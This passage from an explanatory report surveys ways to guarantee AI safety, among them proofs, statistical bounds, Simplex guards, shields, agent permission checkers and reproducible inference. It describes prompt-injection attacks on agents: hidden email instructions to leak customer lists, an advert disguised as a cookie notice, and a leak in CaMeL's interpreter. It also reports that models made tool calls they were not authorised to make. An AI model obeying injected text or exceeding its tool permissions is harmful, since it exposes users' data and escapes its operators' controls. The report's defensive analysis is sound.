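This definition of a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above, whether or not the system is deterministic. At level 8, the verifier tests the system and can calculate how much of the range of possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, it proves an upper bound on the probability of failure. A proof that failure is impossible also belongs at level 9, because it sets the bound at zero.

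The corridor specification is easy to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest formal languages for such requirements, including probabilistic computation tree logic, in which an engineer can write "the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 0.005". It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens next. An engineer could specify something easier to measure instead, but a capable system might meet that specification and still do harm.

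Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian even if they cannot define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in every possible image.

People also have to appear in many world models, and nobody can predict them accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating them like the porter: the model allows a set of behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks every one. For other errors in the world model, they give a simple bound. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least

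$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over a million. A guarantee for a system that runs for years therefore needs a very accurate model, and somebody has to justify the value of ε. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics of world models that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

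In 2024 proofs were also very expensive, even for simple properties of ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of the work, and this has begun to happen. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. These proofs need a model of what the machine's instructions do, which is far easier to write than a model of a busy street.

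### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes.

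The plan has changed a great deal. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning, stopping the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway.

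Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, set out a new plan in May 2026. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million for machine learning into software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also concedes in the plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027.

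According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing ones will finish. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. For further cybersecurity projects, ARIA requires machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about the attacker, and a separate team will try to break each verified system.

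The plan still includes probabilities. As an example of a specification, Ammann gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. Another aim is to extend proofs to models whose probabilities are uncertain, like the corridor with a range of risks on each leg. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on verifying probabilistic models at the University of York and on "supermartingale certificates" at the University of Birmingham.

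A certificate of this kind gives each state a non-negative number that is at least 1 in any failure state and, on average, never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever failing is then at most the number at the start. For the corridor, the certificate can give 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 to the starts of the three legs, 0 to the destination and 1 to a collision. From the start, the average after one step is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.002 = 0.002998, which is below 0.003. The average doesn't rise on the other two legs either, so the risk of a collision is at most 0.3 per cent.

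Finding suitable numbers for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking them is much easier. Ammann wants AI to do the searching and a small trusted program to do the checking, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the certificate.

ARIA changed course for reasons to do with the pace of AI and international politics, so the change is little evidence about whether the probabilistic approach is sound. The programme's main demonstrations will now be proofs about software and hardware. Guarantees about physical systems with people in them, the hardest part of the 2024 proposal, will be tested less than ARIA first planned.

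### Statistical guarantees for learned components

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that engineers can sometimes make conventional software so reliable that it might contain no faults, but that researchers find failures in neural networks too easily for anyone to hope that a network is perfect. Exact proof methods also struggled with large networks. In 2023, even approximate methods could handle only about 10,000 artificial neurons, while practical networks had millions or billions.

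Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee of the form

$$P(\mathrm{err} \le \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the system gets an input wrong in operation, ε is the highest acceptable value of err, and δ is the chance that the evidence is misleading. The 59 clean runs in the refund example give this kind of guarantee, with both ε and δ at 5 per cent. However, err could still exceed ε if the tests happened to miss the system's failures.

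They rank this below two stronger guarantees. A deterministic guarantee means that failures never occur, which they consider infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. A probabilistic guarantee gives a definite probability of failure without the extra doubt δ, but they say practical methods for finding a tight one are missing. The corridor result is probabilistic if the engineer knows the risk on each leg, and statistical if those risks have to be estimated from test runs.

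Bensalem and colleagues do not think a network can meet even the statistical guarantee alone, so they add a monitor that runs beside it. The monitor's designers record the network's internal activity on past inputs, group similar cases and draw a box around each group. Some boxes contain cases that the network got right, and others contain its mistakes. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the activity falls in a box of correct cases and rejects the answer if the activity falls in a box of mistakes.

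The recorded cases in a box also show how often the network errs there. If the network makes no errors on 1,000 independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical formula, puts its error rate in the box below about 3.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Those cases must be separate from the ones the designers used to draw the box, because a box drawn around correct answers will contain few errors.

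This is still a proposal: Bensalem and colleagues give one bound for errors inside a box and another for how reliably the monitor recognises which inputs belong in the boxes, but leave combining the two bounds to future work. A monitor can make any network safe by rejecting every input, so a low error rate is useful only if the monitor accepts most of the inputs the system has to handle.

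## The case for a proved checker around an unproved model

Bensalem and colleagues build their monitor from records of the network's own activity, so engineers can only estimate how often the monitor errs. Supporters of the third position want a guard simple enough to prove correct. The model can then stay probabilistic, and even behave badly, because engineers prove only the guard, which can stop the model.

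### Minimising trust in the AI

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways of assuring a system that contains AI. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to make the AI components themselves reliable through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and testing. In the dependability perspective, they trust those components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems, some of which they can build and verify by conventional methods.

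Bloomfield and Rushby focus on the dependability perspective. Testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough for a critical system, so engineers also rely on understanding how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. They call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative, although the gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan was a kind of guard. They accept that real systems fall on a spectrum between the two perspectives, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the AI behaving well.

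Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the AI strays. Neither needs information about how the AI flies. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this kind of guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. On an ordinary road, as Chambers objected, the guard would itself depend on AI.

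Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make a similar distinction. In their example, AI can run a car's adaptive cruise control if a separate system of radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI drives badly, the collision system keeps intervening and the car becomes unreliable, but not dangerous. Because the safety argument does not depend on what the AI has learned, the AI could even keep learning in service, which the draft aviation standard does not allow.

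### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor and colleagues credit to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers safely test new, complex controllers on critical systems and update controllers while a system was running.

The architecture has a main controller, a fallback controller and a decision module. The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The fallback is simple enough to prove safe, though it may do the job poorly. For example, a car that brakes to a halt avoids the obstacle but doesn't reach its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, since the fallback never has to match what the main controller can do.

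The decision module runs at regular intervals, and each control cycle goes as follows:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out every state the system could pass through before the next check if it took that action.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the decision module lets the action through. Otherwise it gives control to the fallback.
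4. Once the system has recovered, the decision module can return control to the main controller.

Let R be the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Let N(x, a) be the set of states that the system could pass through before the next check if it takes action a in state x. The switching rule is then

$$\text{allow } a \text{ in state } x \text{ only if } N(x,a) \subseteq R.$$

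The proof of safety is by induction over control cycles. Suppose the system starts in R and is still in R at the beginning of some cycle. If the decision module allows the main controller's action, the system stays in R, because the rule permits only actions that keep it there. If the fallback takes over, the system also stays in R, because the fallback can keep it safe from there on. The system therefore begins the next cycle in R, and the same argument applies to every later cycle. No state in R is unsafe, so the system is always safe.

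This argument holds however the main controller chooses its actions, even if the controller is a network that nobody understands or a program that picks actions at random.

### A car that brakes in time

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The fallback brakes at 8 m/s². The car's stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ metres}.$$

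The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car covers 2 metres in that time. The module can therefore leave the learned controller in charge for another cycle only if the lorry is at least 27 metres away.

Suppose the lorry is 28 metres away at one check and 26 metres away at the next. At 28 metres, the decision module waits, because the car will still have 26 metres left at the next check. At 26 metres, waiting would leave only 24, so the module brakes at once and the car stops a metre short of the lorry.

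A careless engineer might have programmed the car to brake when the lorry was less than 25 metres away. The decision module would not have braked at 26 metres. It would have braked at 24, too late to stop, and the car would have hit the lorry at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 metres per second.

The 27-metre limit also assumes that the learned controller keeps the car at a constant speed. If the controller can accelerate the car at 3 m/s², the car might reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need about 25.8 metres to stop after covering just over 2 metres, so the limit has to be about 27.8 metres. The engineer can set this limit by knowing the most the controller could do in one cycle, without predicting whether it will accelerate.

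For this car, a single formula gives the recoverable region. For an aircraft with many interacting variables, engineers usually have to approximate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. If the approximation includes a state from which the fallback cannot recover, the proof fails. If it leaves out too many recoverable states, the fallback takes over needlessly. If an engineer cautiously assumed braking at 5 m/s², the limit would be 42 metres, and the car would brake 15 metres earlier than necessary.

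Some designers calculate switching conditions in advance, which leaves little work for the car's computer. Others have the computer work out where the system could go next during each cycle. This calculation can be more precise, but it has to finish before the cycle ends. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant called Neural Simplex, which lets the safe controller pass some information to the learned one so that the learned controller triggers the fallback less often.

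### What a guard costs

The induction proves something about a mathematical model of the car. For a real system, Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that engineers have to support:

- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system enters an unsafe state.
- The fallback can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the fallback to fail.

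The third claim is easy to overlook. If the learned controller shares a processor with the braking software and uses up all the processor time, the braking software may never run. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, communication links and memory as other things the two might share.

A guard also covers only the hazards its designers considered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A guard that only prevents collisions would not keep a taxi from parking in front of a fire engine, and might cause the taxi to stop there.

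Some interventions are too crude to use often. Passengers would not tolerate a car that kept braking hard, so the main controller has to avoid even safe manoeuvres that would trigger the guard. The guard also limits the AI's performance. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor discards any output that breaks its rules, even one that is better than anything a conventional controller would produce.

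Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding layers, as nuclear power stations do. An operational system runs the plant, a second system intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits without stopping it, and a proved shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, the middle layer could use AI of its own. Engineers would not have to prove that layer safe, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare. They would need a separate calculation to find how reliable the layers are together.

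### Shields

Simplex replaces the main controller when the system gets too close to danger. A *shield* leaves the learned controller in charge but removes unsafe actions from its choices. Engineers often use shields with reinforcement learning, where a system would otherwise learn that an action is dangerous only by trying it.

A strict shield allows only actions that cannot lead to failure, whatever happens in the surroundings. Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of charge away from its charger. Crossing each stretch of floor uses one or two units of charge, and nobody knows which in advance. When the robot is d stretches from the charger, it is guaranteed to return only if it has at least 2d units.

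Suppose the robot is three stretches away with nine units left. If it goes one stretch further, it may have only seven units and would need eight to get back, so the shield removes that action. If it turns back, it will have at least seven units and need only four, so the shield allows that. The learned controller can choose among the actions that remain.

For a larger model, a program can find the safe actions by elimination. It starts with the set of all states that are not failures and removes each state where every action might lead outside the set. Removing those states may make others unsafe, so the program repeats this step until there are no more to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

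A strict shield would leave the robot in the corridor example unable to move, because both of its routes carry some risk of collision. A risk-threshold shield allows action a in state s if the risk would still be acceptable, assuming the robot behaved as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p(s') \le \tau.$$

Here p(s′) is again the lowest achievable probability of a collision from the next state, and τ is the threshold. With τ at 0.5 per cent, the shield blocks the short corridor, with its 2 per cent risk, and allows the long route, with its 0.3 per cent risk.

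However, a threshold on each decision doesn't necessarily limit the risk of the whole trip. Suppose each of the three legs of the long route also has a shortcut, with a risk of 0.35 per cent instead of 0.1. At the start, the shield blocks the shortcut, because the total risk would be about 0.55 per cent. At the start of the second leg, the shortcut and a normal last leg add up to 0.45 per cent, so the shield allows the shortcut. On the last leg, the shortcut's risk is 0.35 per cent, so the shield allows it too. A robot that takes both shortcuts has a collision risk of about 0.8 per cent for the whole trip, although every action passed the test.

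To keep the risk of the whole trip below 0.5 per cent, the shield has to count the risk the robot has already taken. It would then block all three shortcuts, since even one brings the total to 0.55 per cent.

A threshold can also leave the robot with no permitted action, for instance if a wet floor raises the risk on both routes above 0.5 per cent. Some shields avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available and removing only those that are much riskier. The robot then always has a permitted action, but its risk has no fixed upper limit.

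### Permissions for language-model agents

An agent that issues refunds has no braking distance to check, but engineers can still put ordinary code between the language model and its tools. The simplest version is a list of tools the agent may use. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), language models did not reliably keep to such a list even when their instructions named each tool on it. When a separate program hid the forbidden tools and refused any calls to them, the rate of unauthorised calls fell to zero. The program works outside the model, so the result should hold for other models too, but not if an attacker tampers with the list or steals the key that signs users' credentials.

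A list of permitted tools is often too coarse. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), an agent has a tool called send_money, which takes a recipient and an amount. If the agent may use this tool, the model can send money to anyone. ToolFence therefore also checks the values the model supplies. For example, it can require that the recipient come from a particular field in a particular tool's output.

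Much of this work aims to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text the agent will read. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two language models. One receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other reads the outside data but cannot call tools. An interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

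Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the order mentioned in a customer's latest email, and the email contains hidden text telling the agent to send the attacker a list of customers. The second model may be fooled, but it can only return a value, such as an order number. The program has no step that sends a customer list, and nothing in the email can add one. The attacker could still supply the wrong order number, so the policy should also require that the order belong to the customer who sent the email.

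*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured CaMeL's effect on teams of agents. The study ran five language models on 949 tasks each, with an attack hidden in the data. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The remaining attacks worked because one agent passed outside text to another as an instruction. An extended version of CaMeL blocked this, and no attacks succeeded.

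The averages combine very different results for individual models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result covers only the attacks in the test, and a cleverer attack might still work. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is, because the model that writes the program never receives that text.

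This security makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of the failures to the fixed program. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program, so it can't add a step when the data require one, as an ordinary agent can.

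The loss can be greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the program has to anticipate everything that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. They also found an attack that leaves the program intact. Many programs include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent then follows its program exactly and clicks through to the attacker's site.

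### Proving the permission checker

CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary code, but its designers did not prove that it works. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways in which it can leak secrets. In a simplified version of one, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so the interpreter still labels the variable as public. The program can then email an outsider if "rich" is true, and the email reveals that the balance is high.

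Garby and colleagues built a new interpreter and proved its security in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Roughly, their theorem is that changing the untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They had to state it in terms of probabilities because a language model's replies are random. They proved it for the ordinary code that surrounds the model, while the model itself remains unproved.

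In tests on banking tasks, an agent running on this interpreter resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem does not guarantee that every attack fails, because programmers can explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted, which real tasks sometimes require. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate.

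Engineers can also check an agent's program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker to examine every path through a program that CaMeL has written, so it can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. The checker returns any path that breaks a rule, and the language model tries to repair the program.

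Their method can fully express 22 of the 28 policies they took from CaMeL. Most of the other six depend on facts the agent learns only while it runs, such as who has access to a file. In a test with no attackers, both systems blocked 17 of 97 tasks.

Like a monitor that rejects every input, a guard that blocked every task would be useless, so a specification also has to state what the system must be able to do. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes this as two limits:

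$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max}.$$

L_system is the set of behaviours the system can produce, L_max is the set it is allowed to produce, and L_min is the set it must be able to produce. For the refund agent, L_max might exclude refunds above the order price, while L_min would include an ordinary refund for a returned item. The guards described so far mostly enforce L_max. Evidence about L_min comes from tests like those of Peters-Gill and colleagues.

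### Checking the answer

Sometimes an engineer can check an AI system's answer instead of the actions that led to it. If the system reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, whether the system reasoned carefully or guessed.

A checker is *sound* if it accepts only correct answers. With a sound checker, every accepted answer is correct, however unreliable the AI is. Only the waiting time is random. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

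$$P(\text{first success on try } k) = (1-p)^{k-1}\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{expected tries} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

A model that succeeds on one try in 20 needs 20 tries on average. It has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 59 times in a row, by the same calculation as for the 59 clean test runs in the refund example.

Soundness is especially important when correct answers are rare. Suppose the model is right on 1 per cent of tries, and a second AI model checks its work. The second model accepts every correct answer, but also accepts 1 per cent of the wrong ones. In 10,000 tries, it accepts 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

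Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to plans, schedules, software and physical designs. It does not matter how an AI system produced a design if the design passes verification tools that engineers have built and assured in the traditional way. But some designs may be too original for the tools; an aerodynamic simulator, for example, might not be able to handle an aircraft with different left and right sides. For other outputs, such as a strategy for a real-world situation, no reliable checker exists.

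Mathematics is well suited to this approach. Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). Readers of the other 400 or so had to check the arguments themselves or rely on OpenAI. The proof checker Lean rejects a proof if a wrong sign makes a step invalid, so a sign error in an accepted proof can survive only in the theorem's statement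 or the definitions behind it.

### The 4/δ bound

Writing verified software usually takes several stages, and an AI can fail at any of them. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long the process should take. Its model has four stages: the AI writes the code, the code compiles, the AI finds invariants (facts that remain true each time a loop repeats), and an automatic solver completes the proof. Each try at a stage succeeds with probability δ. After a failure, the AI tries the same stage again.

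Each stage takes 1/δ tries on average, so the expected total is

$$4 \times \frac{1}{\delta} = \frac{4}{\delta}.$$

The process takes eight tries on average if half of all tries succeed, and 40 if one in ten does. Dantas and colleagues also prove that the process is certain to finish as long as δ is above zero.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on strong assumptions. One is that every stage has the same chance of success. Suppose three stages succeed on 90 per cent of tries and the fourth on 5 per cent. The expected total is then 3 ÷ 0.9 + 1 ÷ 0.05, or about 23 tries. Putting the average success rate of 69 per cent into the formula gives only about six. Using the lowest rate gives a valid but loose upper limit of 80.

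The model also assumes that the AI never has to return to an earlier stage. In practice, the solver may find an error in the code itself, which would then have to be rewritten. If every failure sent the AI back to the first stage, it would need four successes in a row. At a success rate of one half, that takes 30 tries on average instead of eight.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tries are independent, because an AI model that fails on a problem once may fail for the same reason every time. Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance per try of solving half of a company's problems and can never solve the other half. The average success rate is 25 per cent. If every try independently had that chance of success, only 0.3 per cent of problems would remain unsolved after 20 tries. Instead, about half would remain unsolved, and more tries would not reduce that below half.

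Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 simulated trials, with success rates between 0.1 and 0.9. The process finished in every trial, and the results closely matched their formula. The simulations drew random numbers from the same model the formula assumes, so they confirm that the formula follows from its assumptions but are no evidence that real language models satisfy them. Dantas and colleagues recognise that success rates can drift, and suggest monitoring the rate and resetting the AI's context when it falls too low.

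OpenAI's results suggest how much problems can differ. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and reported solutions or progress on about 9 per cent. With more tries, the model might solve some of the rest quickly and others never. If the checker is sound, these uncertainties affect only the waiting time, and an answer it accepts after 1,000 tries is as certain as one it accepts on the first.

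### Proving the wrong statement

The main objection to relying on checked proofs is that a proof may be correct but prove the wrong thing. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list, and writes the specification "each item in the output is at least as large as the one before". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The engineer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

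Mathematical statements can be wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because there are no negative natural numbers. A formula that uses subtraction may therefore mean something different in Lean than on paper. A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number above 10 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes above 10.

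A theorem can be true and important but not the one a reader had in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The proof did not settle the case without an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof for that case in November, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

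Repeated tries can make the problem worse if the AI writes the statement as well as the proof. Suppose it translates the problem into Lean afresh on each try and gets the translation wrong 5 per cent of the time. It proves half of the wrong versions, because they are easier, but only 1 per cent of the correct ones. In 10,000 tries, Lean will accept about 95 proofs of the right statement and 250 proofs of wrong ones. Nearly three-quarters of the accepted proofs will be valid but useless.

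The simplest remedy is to settle the statement before searching for a proof, and to have people who understand the problem read it. Reading the statement takes far less work than reading the proof, because a theorem of a few lines may need thousands of lines of proof. Engineers can also test a specification by checking that it rejects answers they know are wrong. In the sorting example, trying the empty list as an answer would have exposed the mistake.

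Nikolaou and colleagues restrict how a language model turns a user's request into formal rules. The model can only fill in templates, such as "the agent may do B only after A". Ordinary code rejects any rule that refers to a nonexistent tool and translates the rest into logic. This prevents malformed rules, but the model can still choose the wrong template or leave out something the user wanted, so someone who knows what the user wanted still has to read the rules.

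## Does making a model reproducible make it verifiable?

A sound checker works even if the model it checks gives different answers to the same input. Supporters of determinism want to remove that variation first through *reproducible inference*, which means running a trained model so that the same input always gives bit-for-bit the same output. Engineers can now do this for large language models.

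### Why the likeliest next word can change

To score each possible next token, a language model adds up long lists of numbers. Computers usually store these as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every addition. The order of the additions therefore matters:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

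In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it disappears in rounding. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of additions usually changes because the server changes how many requests it processes together. Many engineers had blamed graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work at the same time and might add their results in whatever order they finish. That explanation is mostly wrong. The company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

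*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the server is handling one request, it splits the row between two processing units to keep both busy, and each adds two of the numbers. When it is handling four requests, each unit adds whole rows from left to right. Suppose the machine keeps three significant digits and the row is 1,000, 4, 4, 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding in pairs gives 1,000 and 8, and their sum, 1,008, rounds to 1,010.

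Real machines keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller. They matter when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. If a different token is chosen, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can become increasingly different.

Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

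Runs can also differ for reasons other than batch size, the number of requests processed together. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that a repeat run in the same process matched the first at only 30 per cent of positions. The cause was one software library's routine for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Disabling that routine made repeat runs identical. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found a few routines for compressed models in which cores add their results in the order they finish.

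### The cost of identical outputs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after the researchers improved the attention routine. A fixed order is slower because the fastest way to divide the work depends on how much work there is.

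Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM, its main open-source rival, also has one, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips.

These modes can slow a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56 per cent. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent. Their alternative keeps the fast routines but fixes the batch size. The server reads each prompt on its own, then generates answers in batches, filling any empty places with dummy requests. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the slower routines and 32.6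 with their method.

By November 2026 the speed penalty had become small in some systems. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fast routines already give the same result at every batch size, and that results vary because the server chooses different routines for different batches. The Detent system fixes those choices in advance, after measuring which routines suit the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Much of this gain can disappear if the traffic changes and the settings do not. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose developers wrote their own routines for batch-invariant text generation, calls the overhead "negligible".

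Xin and colleagues also state exactly what such a system has to achieve. Let x be the prompt, s the random seed and W the fixed model, hardware, software and settings. Let B be everything else happening on the server, such as other people's requests. The output F is reproducible if

$$F(x, s, W, B) = F(x, s, W, B') \quad \text{for all } B \text{ and } B'.$$

In Edwards's terms, B may affect how long the answer takes but not what it is.

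A server can pass many tests of reproducibility and still not be reproducible. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of stored results. For one Llama model, three of the four configurations matched every time. For one Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test.

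Qin and colleagues then built their own server, Vosti, and used proof software to show that it meets a definition much like the one above. The proof for the main program is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of code. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected, and it covers only a single GPU.

Every such guarantee assumes that W stays fixed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, covers only one release on one platform. Customers often cannot tell whether W has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can alter a model's configuration without changing its name, so an old evaluation may describe a system that no longer exists.

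### Debugging and training

Reproducible inference helps most when an engineer wants to see a particular failure again. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. With the ordinary software, the text of the answer changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. An engineer investigating a customer's complaint on a quiet server might therefore never see the answer the customer got on a busy one.

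The share of correct answers stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent at all three loads, so an engineer who only wants to know how often this model gets maths problems wrong can largely ignore the variation.

Reproducibility can also stabilise reinforcement learning. Fast serving software generates the model's answers, and separate training software calculates the probability the model gave each token. If the two programs round differently, the training software adjusts the model as though a slightly different model had written the answers. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues with this mismatch, the average reward rose to 0.733 and then fell to 0.436, while the model's score on a maths competition dropped from 29.2 to 8.5 per cent. When both programs did identical arithmetic, the reward reached 0.843 and training stayed stable.

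Making the arithmetic identical prevented a similar collapse at Thinking Machines Lab, but so did leaving the mismatch in place and correcting for it statistically.

### Checking which model a provider ran

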